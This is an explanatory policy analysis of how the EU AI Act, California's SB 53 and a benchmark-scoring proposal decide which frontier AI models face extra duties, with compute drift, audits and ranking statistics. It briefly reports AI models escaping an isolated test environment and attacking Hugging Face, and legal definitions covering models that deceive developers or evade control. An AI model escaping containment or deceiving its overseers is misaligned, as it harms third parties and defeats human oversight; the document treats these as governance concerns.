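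Much of the difficulty comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers then fine-tune the model with further training and add other improvements. According to Heim and Koessler, such improvements can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If its improvements were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^25.

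Fine-tuning adds little to the total. It usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure that Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They would leave it out, partly because scaling laws describe pre-training and partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, however, includes both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that other models produce.

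A year later, Erben and colleagues were less confident in the proxy. They report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models such as OpenAI's o1 do better by using more computation while they work on an answer, and because developers increasingly train on synthetic data or let models learn by playing against themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters, with specified exclusions. They also say that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

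Computation used while answering is a particular problem for the EU rule because it isn't training. Two customers could use the same model at quite different levels of ability, and its training total would be the same for both. But a capability threshold would have a similar problem, because the law would have to specify how much computation a tester should allow.

### How far a fixed number drifts

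Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations will take 10^25 / r^t after t years. The table shows how sensitive this figure is to r, using two assumed rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
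| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The threshold dates from 2023, so the last column corresponds roughly to the end of 2026. At the slower rate, a developer could by then match a 10^25 FLOP model with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute. At the faster rate, the compute needed would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

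Growth in the size of training runs has the opposite effect. If the largest runs continued to grow four-fold a year, they would be 64 times larger after three years. A company that needed 10^25 operations to reach the frontier at the start would need about 6.4 × 10^26 to stay there.

Whether the EU should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the law is for. The EU would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the slower rate to keep covering models at a fixed level of ability, but raise it to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP to keep covering only frontier models. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, because the second figure is about 1,700 times the first.

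The Act mostly targets the most advanced models at any given time. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to those models, and the European Commission says the term doesn't refer to a fixed level. A developer that reproduces the best model of 2023 with little compute has not built one of the most advanced models of 2026. The fall in the first table is therefore a reason to lower the threshold only where better algorithms let someone match today's best models with unusually little compute.

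This defence works for the Act as written, but it doesn't address concerns about particular dangers. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared. A rule that always follows the frontier doesn't account for this or for changes in society's defences. As training gets cheaper, more people will also be able to build such a model.

Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that the models it covers pose little risk, or cheaper computing may lead smaller companies that find compliance burdensome to train models above it. In the second case, the threshold would lose one of its original advantages, exempting smaller developers.

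### The dispute over updating the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must amend the thresholds and add benchmarks or indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without a new statute, through a delegated act, which lets it change or add to limited parts of a law. In an undated set of answers about the Act, the Commission says it could change the number or introduce additional thresholds to keep singling out the most advanced models.

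LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on the news service MLex's account of an internal note, reports that in February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. The note gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, though it was unclear whether work on them would wait until 2027. If the Commission kept to these priorities, it would review the threshold before working on the criteria that might one day make the threshold less important.

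By April the delay had become a public issue. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which would give outsiders a better number than this prediction.

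If the prediction was right, the threshold now covers more models than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. Raising it would let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, concentrate on fewer developers. But some developers would then no longer have to evaluate models that may be as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023. Frequent changes would also make planning harder for companies, which prepare large training runs well in advance and need to know which rules will apply.

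The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 but kept the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's page for Article 51 still showed that figure and marked no passage as new or amended. The page gave the law as it stood on 27 July, so it does not rule out a change by a later delegated act.

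This slow response weakens the case for a compute trigger, which depends on regulators updating the number. But if the Commission takes years to change one number, which requires no new science of testing, it may struggle even more to keep a capability threshold current, because it would also have to revise the tasks, tools and scoring.

### What covered developers must test

Once a model is in the category, evaluations matter much more. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. A code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, says companies that follow it must write a safety framework, evaluate models before release and submit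 reports on them.

Christoph complains that evaluation methods are advancing faster than the standards needed to compare their results. He wants every report to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited its abilities and which statistical tests they used. A regulator in another country could then judge the result without repeating the work. A legislature that later wanted to set a capability threshold could also use these reports to see how scores varied across developers and methods.

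EU law limits how much testing the AI Office can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a public measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to model evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

A suitable evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by how realistic the test is, whether it can detect meaningful changes in performance, how closely it relates to the risk and how rigorous the measurement is. An evaluation is necessary if no other gives at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and any intrusion into the company's business or systems. Balancing then means judging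 whether the information is worth that burden for this model and this company.

They illustrate the method with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- **HonestCyberEval** points the model to sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to run. Failure is informative because the task is so simplified, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
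- **BountyBench** is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task, but it takes considerable effort to set up.
- **CyberGym** uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives stronger statistical evidence. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A regulator could start with the least demanding test and require a more demanding one if the model did well or other evidence suggested a higher risk. Using compute as a first filter follows the same logic, since a simple measurement decides which models must undergo a more demanding one. The weakness of using a test as the first filter is that, unlike a count of training operations, its result depends on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities.

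How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. Mougan and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out the minimum information a suitable test must provide, how to tell when two tests are equally effective, and how to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without losing information, but they give no date for this work. Until there are better answers, a developer could dispute whether an evaluation was proportionate even if nobody disputed its result.

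However, EU courts may be fairly tolerant of imperfect tests. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion when a decision requires a complex, case-by-case assessment of evidence that a court could make no better. A Commission decision that weighed several evaluations might therefore be upheld on weaker evidence than a British prosecutor would need to convict a driver. A single score fixed in law would leave regulators less discretion, and disputes would probably focus on whether the score was accurate.

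### When capability could take over

Heim and Koessler argue that other measures become more relevant as scaling laws cease to hold and compute becomes a worse proxy for risk, but they give no date for this shift. The weakening that Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that the shift has begun, although they still considered compute the best measure available before deployment.

The EU could respond sooner than a country that needed a new statute, because Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. One study in the Joint Research Centre's collection contains a proposed formula for combining them. A delegated act could make a high score a second reason to notify the Commission, which would cover capable models trained with little compute. A benchmark that only triggered notification would not have to be as reliable as one that could block a release.

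Compute would probably still have a role once evaluations improve, because a developer can notify the Commission of a planned training run before there is any model to test. Better evaluations could replace compute in deciding which finished models carry the extra duties. The case for using compute for that purpose holds only while it predicts capability better than the available tests measure it.

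## The case for letting developers set thresholds and checking them, as in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 also uses training compute to decide which developers it covers. It requires the largest of them to write their own capability thresholds, publish them and keep to them. Supporters think that nobody yet knows enough to write such thresholds into a statute, and that the developers' disclosures will supply some of the missing knowledge.

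### Which developers have which duties

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, gives the two groups different duties.

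| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them | No | Yes |
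| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold has to report a serious incident, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it if it fails to report one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though a company could commit several violations.

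The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

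SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public could find it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer testing for weapons risk therefore has to compare the model's help with what a person could learn from a search engine or a library.

### Who draws the line

A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects. Several concern management, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to incidents. Others concern testing, including how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe how the company uses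 outside evaluators and incorporates national and international standards.

Under SB 53, the developer chooses the capability, the level, the test and how much evidence it needs before it considers a threshold crossed. The statute specifies only that there may be several tiers.

Legislators considered saying more about capabilities in the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes committee amendments that required developers to include capability thresholds, as part of a package to strengthen transparency and accountability. A later analysis for the Assembly says the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" was merged into its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators treated thresholds as something for companies to disclose, with no suggestion that the state would set them.

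Once a company publishes its framework, its thresholds have legal force, because the Attorney General can seek a fine if the company fails to follow the framework. California therefore already has capability thresholds that change a developer's legal duties, but each large developer writes its own.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to withhold a model that reaches a particular test score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to weigh all the evidence, because a court could easily decide whether the first promise had been broken but would struggle to decide whether the second had.

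Under the law, a false statement about risk is also not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested a model competently but wrongly concluded and reported that it was below a threshold would probably not be fined for the statement. That seems fair while tests are unreliable, but it means the public bears most of the harm from a false negative.

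### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes largely from a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. In that study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that there were no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. They recommended policies that would produce evidence, so that legislators could make better decisions later, but didn't endorse any bill.

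The case for this approach starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts early may make rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden improvement in AI. Governments can act early by requiring disclosure. This adds little work for companies, which already produce much of the information for their own use, and a mistaken disclosure rule does less harm than a mistaken ban.

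Bommasani and colleagues support this with the example of the tobacco and oil industries, where companies knew more about the harm their products did than the public or legislators could find out. Independent assessment could have given governments the evidence earlier. They say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

AI developers were disclosing fairly little when the study appeared. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

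*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied the same argument to SB 53 a year after it passed. Because developers have much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California go further than SB 53 by strengthening the organisations that evaluate and assess models, getting enough information about serious incidents and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. It also warns that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape the system for years.

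The two reports are not independent. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI. A third contributor now works for the state office that receives developers' reports. These connections are a reason to look closely at what evidence the law will produce, though they don't make the argument wrong.

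### How much the evidence will show

A legislature that wanted to set its own capability threshold would need to compare results across developers. The California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the duties it imposed are much looser. Each developer summarises assessments that it carried out under its own framework, with no common test, format or measure of uncertainty, so two companies' reports on the same danger might not be comparable.

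The public also sees only part of the evidence. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, where it is safe, describe what they removed and why. They send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include anything from the summaries.

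Incident reports could be the most valuable evidence, because researchers could use them to check test results against real events. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

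In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, California Governor Gavin Newsom was asking experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as this to the legal definition, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the existing law as setting a high bar for what companies must report.

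A high bar for reporting would produce too few reports to show much. If California received none for three years, the true rate of incidents could still be one a year. At that rate, assuming incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, there would be a 5% chance (e^-3) of three years without one. CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. With 80 independent reports, the standard error would be about 11% of the estimated rate. Most of these incidents would be much less serious than a catastrophe, but researchers could at least study whether models with higher scores caused more of them.

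Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition, because in other industries too many minor reports had hidden the important ones. They wanted the agency to review the reports often and widen the definition as it learned. They also noted that companies and professionals often fail to report even when the law requires it. SB 53 follows their advice to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, but it doesn't let the office widen the definition on its own.

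No one who makes this argument gives a date by which there will be enough evidence. Bommasani and colleagues' own example of seat belts shows why a date matters. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the American government did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from manufacturers. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle rules for AI.

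### A yearly review of who is covered

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that suits SB 53's purposes. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

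The California Department of Technology accepted comments until the end of May 2026 through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, with a separate field for each definition. It had not published a draft there at that stage. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports still showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

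The department could in principle recommend defining a frontier model by its capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues said that governments should be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* lists benchmark performance and the number of commercial users among the measures they discussed. But the law's preference for definitions that are simple, verifiable and can be applied early is a strong reason to keep defining frontier models by compute.

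The department's task doesn't include reviewing the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks, so it could report every year until 2030 without saying whether a company had set its threshold for biological weapons at the right level.

Even the yearly report's advice on which developers to cover has no effect unless the legislature acts on it. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change coverage by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the Assembly's later analysis. The European Commission has been slow to change its compute threshold even though it can do so without a new statute, and California has made the same kind of change harder by requiring legislation.

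SB 53 covers only the frontier, but the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require another law.

### What developers have done with their own thresholds

Large developers had set thresholds before SB 53 required them to. Bommasani and colleagues collected several announcements from the first half of 2025, which show how differently companies word their thresholds.

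Anthropic said in February that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. At the time, it required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

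In February, OpenAI rated its risk as "Medium" for these weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. In April, it said that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "High" threshold, and that it expected them to do so soon. One of those models, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study, but OpenAI evidently didn't consider this kind of expertise enough for a model to cross that threshold.

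Google also had an early-warning threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for cyberattacks. This meant Google thought a revised model might reach the "critical capability level" within months, making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper.

Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about roughly the same thing, a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. But "significantly help" and "meaningfully help" don't specify how much help counts, and one threshold referred to people with a science degree and the other to novices. The two companies could test the same model, get the same results, and still disagree about whether it had crossed their thresholds.

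Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 is still a good argument for letting developers set thresholds. The company applied safeguards on uncertain evidence. A regulator that had to prove the model was above a statutory threshold could not have required those safeguards, because Anthropic itself had not shown that it was. Tests often fail to rule a capability out, and in those cases a company can choose to be cautious without having to satisfy a court.

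OpenAI went through a similar process with a more serious threshold in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and in September it declared that the model had. OpenAI acknowledged this danger despite having a commercial reason to deny it, which suggests that developers will not always find their own models safe. But OpenAI had defined the level and judged the evidence itself, and SB 53 did not require anyone else to agree.

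### Whether a developer can move its own line

Under SB 53, a developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can change it without permission. It must publish any material modification of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification, and a company could raise a threshold shortly before a new model would have crossed it and still comply with its own framework.

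Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. A company may have good reasons to do this, since a threshold based on a poor test should change when a better test appears. Kasirzadeh's finding that the first version lacked a rigorous justification for its numbers would have been a reason to revise them. But an outsider who reads only the company's justification will find it hard to tell such a correction from a weakening of its commitments.

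Competition makes it more tempting for developers to loosen their thresholds. If one does so and releases its models sooner, its rivals will have a reason to follow, and each could honestly justify the change. Bommasani and colleagues also worried that competitive pressure could discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks, and wanted public policy to make sure that developers followed the practices they announced.

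Some parts of SB 53 make it harder to cheat. A company that secretly applies a weaker threshold than the one it has published risks a fine. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on the investigation. These rules protect against concealment, but they don't stop a company from lowering its standards openly.

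### What audits can check

Defenders of the approach answer that outsiders should audit the developers, but SB 53 requires very little outside auditing. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and state in its reports how far they were involved, but one that had involved them very little could comply by saying so.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone is not enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and experts have to interpret them. Financial auditors handle the same problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion. An AI auditor would get secure access to models, training processes, governance records and staff, then check the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

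They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
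- **AAL-3** moves further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet technically and organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

If a law exempted a developer from extra duties whenever its own tests put a model below the threshold, the state would be relying on the developer not to have hidden a worse result or made a deliberately poor effort at elicitation. Brundage and colleagues say that no auditor can yet rule out such deception, because AAL-4 is not yet feasible. They recommend research and early trials to make the higher levels possible, but give no year for either.

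An audit at the lower levels could still improve on the current law by confirming that the company ran the tests it described, on the right version of the model, and applied the safeguards its framework required. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, rather than only check against the company's. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, since a change to the model or its software can make a conclusion out of date within days.

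Judging whether the threshold is in the right place is harder. Accountants can say that a company's accounts are wrong because there are rules for accounts. An AI auditor can compare a framework with industry practice, but if the whole industry has set its thresholds too high, a company that has done the same could pass. Audits can therefore stop a developer from breaking its own rules well before they can show that the rules are good.

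Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This relative threshold would cover an efficient model that California's compute threshold missed. Someone would have to determine how many months behind a model was, but a mistake would only result in an unnecessary audit or a missed one.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they'll be invited back. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported his remarks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from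 the industry, and that an official body supervise them. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit if audits became more common.

### From company thresholds to state standards

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and her co-authors. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The bills that New York and Illinois were considering in June 2025 shared SB 53's central idea, that companies should adopt and publish protocols for the most severe risks. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the bills went further than SB 53 by including annual third-party audits. Neither the protocols nor the audits would have the state set the capability thresholds.

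In California, support for leaving standards to developers has weakened. Legislators passed two laws in 2026 to certify independent verifiers and register AI auditors, though the deadlines for the state's preparations fall in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel wants the state to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, and wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

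According to CalMatters, the panel also proposed that the state license auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Officials might assign auditors to companies, which would deal with the pressure that Saurous described. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These changes would address several weaknesses in the evidence that SB 53 produces, while still relying on checking what developers say.

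Some developers also want a stronger law. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. It would also apply to models before their developer had decided which of its thresholds they had crossed.

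Bonta has sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the suit singled OpenAI out. To win on these claims, Bonta would have to show that the company's testing was inadequately secured and monitored, but not that its models had reached a particular level of ability.

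The panel's most drastic proposal, which would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system, also would not require a reliable capability test. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, so the order would depend on what the system had done and how the company had responded.

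## The case for a capability threshold now, revised every six months

California leaves capability thresholds to developers, and the EU counts training compute while it waits for better tests. A regulator could also set a capability threshold using existing tests and revise it often. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a way for the EU to do this, which is to combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compare it with a reference model's. A model that scored at least as high as the reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act.

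The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice, so it gives the authors' opinion, not the Commission's. Hobbhahn also runs Apollo Research, which in 2024 called AI evaluation nascent and not yet ready for law. The two positions are compatible because the proposal would use the tests only to rank models against each other, not to show that a model is dangerous or safe.

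### How the score works

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six public benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro** has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond** has questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- **MATH-level-5** is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval** has short programming tasks.
- **SWE-bench Verified** tests whether a model can work as a software engineer. The regulator would use about 50 of its 500 tasks to save money.
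- **MLE-Bench** does the same for machine-learning engineering, again in a shortened version.

A benchmark qualifies if researchers generally accept it, if it measures general ability or tests a skill that the other benchmarks don't, and if the best models haven't saturated it. It should also be public, and a run should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than about three days.

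The regulator would specify how to run each test. For the question sets, the model gets no worked examples and writes out its reasoning before answering. For the engineering tasks, it gets a command line, a Python tool and a code-editing tool. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best possible elicitation, because they only need to find differences between models.

To combine the results, the regulator keeps many models' scores on each benchmark and standardises them by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so this sum mostly separates strong models from weak ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of general ability.

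They tried the method on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. The weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variation between the models, and the formula was:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally once their scores are on a common scale. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the formula because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each percentage point counts for more.

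The weights add up to 10.15, so a model with the same score on all four benchmarks crosses the threshold at (0.99 + 5.25) / 10.15, or about 61.5%.

### Which models would have crossed

These are the results for five of the 33 models, with benchmark scores in per cent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 1.78 |
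| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 1.903 + 1.174 + 1.040 + 1.641 − 5.25 = 0.508. The table has 0.52 because Hobbhahn and colleagues used unrounded weights. Both values are well below the line. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model, nearly four times the Act's compute threshold. The Act therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but a capability threshold at GPT-4o's level would have left it out.

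Meta could use such a result without any change in the law, since developers may already cite benchmarks to rebut the presumption. The Commission would still have to decide which reference model to accept.

Rounding matters more for GPT-4o, the reference model. With the published weights, its score is 0.977, just below the threshold it is meant to set. A law would have to give the weights to more decimal places or specify how to round the score.

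A test setting can greatly affect a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens, the units of text that a model produces, before it submitted an answer. A developer that followed such a procedure honestly would have reported a capable model as one of the weakest. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. This is probably one of the few missing scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated statistically. They call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

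The choice of reference model matters more than any of these errors. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview, with a score of 2.79, only two would have reached the threshold, and a model with equal scores on all four benchmarks would have needed about 79% on each. Statistics can't determine which reference is right. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the enforcement authority to choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. They picked GPT-4o arbitrarily as of February 2025, and say that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

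### Screening out weak models

Most developers wouldn't have to run every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, which would have screened out 19 of the 33 models. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed this second stage would be tested on the expensive engineering tasks and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative, but they would not have screened out any model at or above the GPT-4o threshold at either stage.

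The second stage would need clearer wording before it went into a law. It excludes a model that scores lower than "40% and 45% respectively", and Llama 3.1 405B is below the first figure but just above the second. A lawyer could argue either that the model was excluded or that it had to take the remaining tests.

### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when the data changed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

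| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.81 |

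A tau of 0.97 means only 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call the analysis preliminary.

Most of those pairs, such as the strongest and second strongest models, are irrelevant to a legal threshold, because what matters is whether a model near the line stays on the same side. Independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark gives the combined score a standard deviation of about 0.13. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below the line, so if the line stayed fixed, noise of that size would push the model over it about 35% of the time. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is more noise than a change of prompting style would cause. With half as much noise, the model would still cross about one time in five.

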